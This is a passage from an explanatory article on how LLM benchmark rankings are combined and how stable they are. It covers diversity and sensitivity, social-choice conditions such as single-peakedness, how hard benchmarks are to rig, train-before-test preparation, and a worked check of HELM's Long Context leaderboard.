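
Because sensitivity here covers only the top fifth of the models, the same MRC means very different things in benchmarks of different sizes:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Models in the top fifth | Smallest move that gives an MRC of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCode | 3 | 41 | 8 | 4 places |
| HELM accuracy, fairness and robustness | 16, 14 and 14 | 67 | 13 | 6 places |
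| HEIM (seven benchmarks) | 7 to 60 | 26 | 5 | 2 places |

More diverse benchmarks were again more sensitive, but the correlations were weaker, at 0.61 for Kendall distance and 0.50 for MRC. More than half of the benchmarks had an MRC of at least 0.5, though a HEIM benchmark reaches that value if only one model moves two places in a list of five.

HEIM's automatically scored aesthetics benchmark had an MRC of 0.5 and a Kendall distance of 0.4, so four of the ten pairs changed order. Reversing the first three models and swapping the last two would produce these values. No model moves far, but the new order is only slightly closer to the old one than a random shuffle, which would reverse five pairs on average. This matters to anyone choosing an image generator from the top of that list, even though the numbers come from only five models.

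Zhang and Hardt suggest that missing scores weakened the correlations. Calculating diversity requires a rank for every model on every task, so they estimated each missing score from models with similar results. These estimates probably make the tasks look more alike than they are. The small top groups also add noise. With five models, one more reversed pair raises the Kendall distance by 0.1, and MRC can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.

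The ordinal experiments also include a Constant and a Random benchmark, each with 100 tasks and 1,000 models. For Random, Zhang and Hardt ranked only the top ten models and searched the other 990 for models to add, to imitate an almost unlimited supply of newcomers. Random was an outlier, which they attribute to this larger pool. They say real rankings could also become less stable as leaderboards grow. The worst case for a fixed top group cannot improve as more models become available, because none of the new ones has to be added.

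### How much the correlations can support

Zhang and Hardt fitted their trend lines to all the points, including the reference benchmarks, with ten points for the cardinal benchmarks and thirteen for the ordinal ones. The paper reports no correlations for the real benchmarks alone. The reference benchmarks Constant and Random lie at opposite ends of the diversity scale by design, and two such points can create much of a correlation by themselves.

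In a hypothetical set of eleven benchmarks, diversity and sensitivity are uncorrelated. Diversity averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and sensitivity averages 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Adding artificial points at (0, 0) and (1, 0.5) raises the correlation from 0 to 0.53, close to what Zhang and Hardt report for the ordinal benchmarks. BenchBench's documentation links to notebooks that reproduce the paper's figures, so readers can repeat the analysis without the artificial points.

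Even with the artificial points included, the ordinal result is uncertain. The usual 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.50 with thirteen points runs from −0.07 to 0.82. For the cardinal correlation of 0.96 with ten points, it runs from 0.84 to 0.99. Both calculations treat the benchmarks as independent, but the three HELM benchmarks rank the same 67 models, the seven HEIM benchmarks rank the same 26, and MMLU is one of Open LLM's six tasks.

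The trend lines add little evidence. Zhang and Hardt force them through the origin, which is reasonable because a benchmark with no diversity has no sensitivity. But neither diversity nor sensitivity can be negative, so a line through the origin slopes upwards even when the two are unrelated.

Zhang and Hardt state their main comparison in two ways. In the introduction, they write that all existing benchmarks do "no better than" a straight line from Constant to Random. In the results section, they say only that the cardinal benchmarks are roughly comparable with that line.

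The stronger version doesn't fit the ordinal results. If Random is more sensitive than a line fitted to all the points would predict, some real benchmarks must lie below the fitted line. They are then also below the steeper line from Constant to Random, so they are more stable than it predicts for their diversity. The weaker version has the opposite problem with GLUE, which is much less stable than the line from Constant to Random predicts. MRC can't exceed 1, so at GLUE's diversity of 0.16 that line can't be much higher than 0.16, but GLUE's MRC is 0.72.

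Sensitivity also measures the worst case, so it shows how far a ranking can move, not how far it usually moves. Random reweighting can still change which model comes first. When Sha and Zhao tried 10,000 random sets of weights on the second Open LLM Leaderboard, the leading model changed in 38% of cases, and in 12% when the weights stayed close to equal. Their result covers only first place on one leaderboard.

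Open LLM and GLUE differ in their models as well as their tasks. A cleaner experiment would keep the models fixed and vary only the tasks. The seven HEIM benchmarks come closest to this, but the sensitivity of each is measured on only five models, and those five may differ between benchmarks.

### How few tasks reproduce the full ranking

In an appendix, Zhang and Hardt also examined diversity by testing whether a few tasks could recover a benchmark's overall ranking, as they should if the tasks mostly agree. For each subset size from one to six tasks, they drew 1,000 random subsets, ranked the models on each, and recorded the smallest distance from the full ranking. They left out BigCode, which has only three tasks.

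The results broadly matched the diversity values. HEIM's automatically scored image quality benchmark and Open LLM, the most diverse real benchmarks of their kinds, needed the most tasks to get close to the full ranking. HEIM's human-rated image quality benchmark and VTAB needed fewer. Zhang and Hardt conclude that less diverse benchmarks may contain redundant tasks.

Zhang and Hardt acknowledge that the number of tasks in a benchmark affects the result. A suite of three tasks can never need more than three, however much its tasks disagree. Measuring the share of tasks instead of the number would create a different problem, because a designer could lower the share by adding copies of existing tasks.

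A benchmark with more possible subsets also has more chances of containing one that happens to match its full ranking. VTAB has 171 pairs of tasks, while Open LLM has only 15. For MMLU, 1,000 draws cover a tiny fraction of the 36 million possible sets of six subjects, so a better set may well exist. Zhang and Hardt also picked the best subset by comparing it with the full ranking, so the experiment doesn't show that the same few tasks would rank new models correctly.

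## What later work says about the trade-off and about combining scores

Arrow's theorem only rules out a method that works for every possible combination of rankings, a condition called universality. A method that fails in general may still work on real benchmarks if their rankings follow a pattern. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko and colleagues argue that these rankings often do, so universality is the condition to give up. They treat metrics such as accuracy, running time and output length as the voters, and these metrics have well-known trade-offs. For instance, larger models tend to be more accurate but slower.

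### Rankings with a single peak

The best-known pattern of this kind is single-peakedness. Rankings are single-peaked if we can place the models along a line so that every voter has a favourite point on it and ranks models lower as we move away from that point in either direction. Gordienko and colleagues give an example from HELM's results on MMLU's questions about human aging:

| Metric | Best | Middle | Worst |
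|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 (November 2023) | GPT-4 (June 2023) | GPT-3.5 |
| Running time | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 (June) | GPT-4 (November) |
| Output length | GPT-4 (June) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 (November) |

The line runs from the November GPT-4 through the June GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. A different model comes first on each metric, but the June GPT-4, in the middle, never comes last, which is all the condition requires with three models.

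Duncan Black proved in 1948 that a majority vote on each pair of models cannot produce a cycle if the rankings are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd. When the voters are sorted by where their favourites lie on the line, the middle voter's favourite beats every model to its right, because the middle voter and all voters to the left prefer it, and together they are a majority. The same argument applies to the models on its left, so it beats all the others. Removing it and repeating the argument gives the rest of the ranking. In the example, the June GPT-4 wins, and GPT-3.5 then beats the November GPT-4 by two metrics to one.

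On MMLU's formal logic questions, by contrast, GPT-4, Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5 each come last on one of the same three metrics, so no ordering of the models along a line fits all three rankings. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4.

These two cases show a weakness in using diversity as a stand-in for universality. By Zhang and Hardt's formula, the formal logic rankings have a diversity of 1 and the human aging rankings 0.89, both well above the 0.67 expected from three random rankings. Yet only the formal logic rankings produce a cycle. High diversity makes the mean win rate fragile, but it doesn't show that every rule based on rankings must fail.

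Gordienko and colleagues study two other patterns that prevent cycles. Rankings are group-separable if every set of models can be split into two groups so that each metric ranks one group entirely above the other, though metrics may differ on which group is on top. Rankings are distance-restricted to degree 1 if no two metrics disagree on more than one pair of models.

Gordienko and colleagues tested 83 sets of models with 42 sets of metrics, for a total of 3,486 settings. In 1,426 of them (41%), the rankings were single-peaked on all 57 MMLU subjects. But when they searched for majority cycles, they found at least one in 51 subjects. In 44 subjects, adding a model flipped the average-rank order of two others.

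The results are compatible because the tests differ. The search for cycles covered about 30,000 combinations of three metrics and three models per subject, and one cycle was enough to count. The test for single peaks used small sets of models, and four of its six metrics were slightly different ways of counting correct answers. When all the metrics in a set were of this kind, 99% of settings passed, compared with 33% when at least one metric measured speed or length.

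So the pattern is most common where the voters nearly agree, which is also where Zhang and Hardt would expect stability. But of the 760 cases in which accuracy, time and length each had a different winner, a third still met at least one of the three conditions. Single-peaked rankings were less common with more models. With three metrics, 93% of rankings of three models were single-peaked, against 78% for random rankings. With seven models, the figures were 33% and 0.4%. Real rankings have far more structure than random ones, but a leaderboard with a hundred models is unlikely to be single-peaked throughout.

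The argument is harder to apply to tasks. Accuracy and speed suggest a natural ordering of models from large to small, but no comparable ordering connects sentiment analysis, grade-school mathematics and common sense. A suite also has many more tasks than these experiments had metrics, and the share of single-peaked rankings fell from 77% with three metrics to 39% with six. The theorems cover only the ranking within each subject, not the separate rule Gordienko and colleagues use to combine the 57 subject rankings, which picks the most central one.

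A majority vote can work even without these patterns. On OpenML, a collection of datasets for older kinds of classifiers, only four of 80 datasets had any of them, but 40 had a complete majority ranking and 61 had a model that beat every other. For the rest, Gordienko and colleagues recommend a shortlist, the smallest group of models that each beat every model outside it. Adding a model can't change the order of two existing models under majority voting, but it can create a cycle, as happens when GPT-3.5 is added to GPT-4 and Qwen1.5 on formal logic.

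### Training on the test

Stability can mean that a ranking holds when the test questions change, as well as when the other models change. When Gordienko and colleagues redrew the test questions at random, majority rankings based on accuracy, time and length stayed the same in 76% of samples.

Developers can also train a model on the test itself. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) counted how many tasks a developer would have to train on to bring a given model to the top. The tasks are again the voters. They assumed that training on a task gives the model a perfect score on that task and changes nothing else. They did this calculation for every model under four rules, and the table lists the medians.

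| Rule | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

The mean win rate, which violates independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), is the hardest to manipulate in this way. Suppose the leader of a large leaderboard has an average score of 0.70 and a mean win rate of 0.95, and a middling model has 0.45 and 0.50. A perfect score on a task is far above what the leader usually gets, so the middling model can overtake the leader's average by training on 45% of the tasks. But first place on a task is only slightly better than the leader's usual place, so overtaking the leader's win rate takes 90% of the tasks. Pairwise majority never requires more than half the tasks, rounded up (29 of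 MMLU's 57 subjects), because a model that comes first on that many can't lose a majority vote.

The medians describe typical models, but developers of models already near the top have the most to gain. On BIG-Bench Hard, 0.98% of models could take first place by training on at most five tasks when scores are averaged, compared with 0.49% under the mean win rate and 0.33% under pairwise majority. The margins of error are too large to distinguish the last two figures. On MMLU under the mean win rate, only one of the 22 models could do so, and it must be the current leader, which needs no training.

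Researchers who analysed HELM in 2023 nevertheless concluded that the mean win rate is unreliable and gameable. Both findings can be true, because developers can also game it by entering more models. Suppose model A beats model B on six of ten tasks, and B's developer also enters a slightly weaker copy of B that ranks directly below it on every task. B beats the copy on all ten tasks, but A beats the copy on only six. B now has 14 wins to A's 12, whereas A led 6 to 4 without the copy.

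Such copies don't affect average scores, but a developer can raise its model's average by training on a few of the tasks. Which problem is worse depends on the leaderboard. An operator can limit the number of entries per developer, but outsiders can rarely check what a company trained its model on.

### Giving every model the same preparation

Model rankings may also differ between tasks because some models are better prepared for some tests. One model may have seen many trivia questions in training and another many mathematics problems. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tried to remove this difference by training every model on a benchmark's own training data before testing the model on that benchmark.

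They used 61 openly available models from six families and 24 benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. For each combination of model and benchmark, they fine-tuned the model for five passes over the training data at three learning rates and kept the version that did best on separate validation data. This gave 1,464 fine-tuned models to test.

The average Kendall correlation between two benchmarks' rankings rose from 0.52 to 0.76, with increases for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The average share of model pairs that two benchmarks ranked in opposite order (the Kendall distance, or half of one minus the correlation) fell from 24% to 12%. The average correlation between NQ-Open, a trivia benchmark, and the others rose from 0.23 to 0.74. A single underlying factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70%.

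Zhang and colleagues don't express this as diversity. By a rough conversion that assumes approximately normal scores, the diversity of the 24 benchmarks would fall from about 0.3 to about 0.1, so a combined ranking should also become more stable.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning had created this agreement by making all models alike. They ranked the models by how well each predicted ordinary text before any fine-tuning. For base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, this ranking had an average correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, so the shared order reflects something the models already had. For instruction-tuned models, the correlation was only 0.51.

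The models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, which makes it easier for their rankings to agree across tasks. The main factor rises with the amount of computation used to train them. Leading models are much closer to each other, and their order could still vary from task to task. But rankings of the same 61 models agreed far less without the extra training, so the range of sizes can't explain the improvement.

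Whether equal preparation discards information depends on what the ranking is for. Zhang (2026) explains in the blog post *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree* that ordinary leaderboards show which model works best immediately, while rankings after training show which adapts best to new data. A head start in mathematics is mostly noise to a company that plans to fine-tune a model, but it is an advantage to someone who wants help with a calculation today, and a ranking that removes it is less useful to that person.

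Equal preparation also requires choosing which data to use, since many benchmarks no longer come with training data. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found that one model's accuracy on a mathematics test varied by more than 16 points depending on which dataset they used to prepare it.

Their alternative trains the model with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Training starts with one question whose answer is known. It then moves to the benchmark's own questions, without their answers, and rewards the model when its response matches the one it gives most often. Changing the first question changed accuracy by less than one point, and accuracy was nearly the same on questions held out from training.

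This method also made the rankings on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, more similar. In published results, versions of a Qwen mathematics model fine-tuned for reasoning beat the original by an average of 27 points. After Wang and Heckel gave all of them the same preparation, the gap almost disappeared, though versions trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, kept an advantage.

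### How leaderboards combine scores now

HELM, the main example of a win-rate benchmark in the 2024 paper, later switched to mean scores. Its Capabilities leaderboard of March 2025 ranks models by their mean score on five tests. Stanford CRFM (2025) dropped the mean win rate because it depends on which models are compared and because small changes in scores can invert ranks. The dependence on which models are compared is the violation of IIA. Rank inversions matter most when many models are nearly level on a task, since a one-point change can then move a model many places. HELM's later leaderboards for long documents and for Arabic, which Mai, Taleb and Elhagry (2025) describe in *HELM Arabic*, also report mean scores.

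Like all averages, the new rule has the weakness that its rankings depend on how much weight each test gets. Gemini 2.0 Flash led the Capabilities leaderboard with 0.679 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 0.674, mainly because of its score on olympiad mathematics. Other models came first on the other four tests. A somewhat lower weight on mathematics would probably have changed the leader. Some weights also depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. Stanford CRFM converted one test's scores from a range of 1 to 10 into a range of 0 to 1. Dividing by ten would have been about as natural, and would have made every gap on that test a tenth smaller.

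Zhang and Hardt analysed MTEB, the suite for text embeddings, as a benchmark that averages scores. According to Gordienko and colleagues, it has since adopted the Borda count, which is equivalent to the mean win rate when there are no ties.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks to place language models on one scale. Such an index has to account for some benchmarks being harder than others. If it estimates difficulty from the models' results, adding new models can change those estimates and therefore the scores of older models.

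| Leaderboard | Rule | Can new models reorder old ones? | Can label noise that keeps each task's order change the ranking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Classic and Lite | mean win rate | yes | no |
| HELM Capabilities, Long Context and Arabic | mean score | no | yes |
| MTEB | Borda count | yes | no |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | one fitted scale | yes, if they affect the estimates of difficulty | yes, if the fit uses the size of the scores |

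For HELM, new models are no longer a practical concern, because HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy* rules out new evaluations on its leaderboards.

### Checking a leaderboard by hand

A reader can test a ranking with a spreadsheet if the leaderboard shows the score on each task. HELM's Long Context leaderboard from September 2025 is a small example, with eleven models and five tasks: two question-answering tests with many irrelevant documents (SQuAD and HotPotQA), multiple-choice questions about a novel, summaries of a novel, and a search for one request in a long conversation. The table below shows the top five models. The last column, which is not on the leaderboard, counts each model's wins against all ten rivals, with a tie as half a win.

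| Model | SQuAD | HotPotQA | Novel questions | Novel summaries | Conversation search | Mean | Wins out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.588 | 46 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.160 | 0.208 | 0.530 | 32.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.151 | 0.216 | 0.527 | 35 |
| Palmyra X5 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.146 | 0.256 | 0.525 | 33.5 |
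| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.161 | 0.215 | 0.519 | 36 |

GPT-4.1 beats GPT-4.1 mini on all five tasks, so no choice of weights can reverse their order. The tasks also differ in how much they affect the mean. Across all eleven models, HotPotQA scores range from 0.35 to 0.70, but summary scores range only from 0.11 to 0.176. HotPotQA therefore has about five times as much influence, although the two tasks have equal weight.

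The next step is to vary the weights, most simply by leaving out one task at a time. Without HotPotQA, GPT-4.1 mini falls from second place to fifth, while GPT-4.1 stays first. Ranking by wins instead of the mean also changes the order, with Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4.1 mini trading places.

If the leaderboard uses win rates, it helps to rank the top models again without the weaker ones. Among these five alone, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.0 Flash have the same number of wins. Maverick is ahead in the full table only because Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite scores between them on summaries.

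Each task has 100 questions, so a correct answer on one of the question-answering tests adds 0.01 to that task's score. GPT-4.1 mini's lead over Maverick across all five tasks equals about five such answers. The table gives good reason to rank GPT-4.1 first, but hardly any to rank the next four in a particular order. Someone choosing among those four should compare scores on the task closest to their own work, which could mean choosing Palmyra X5 for searching long conversations and GPT-4.1 mini for questions that draw on several documents.
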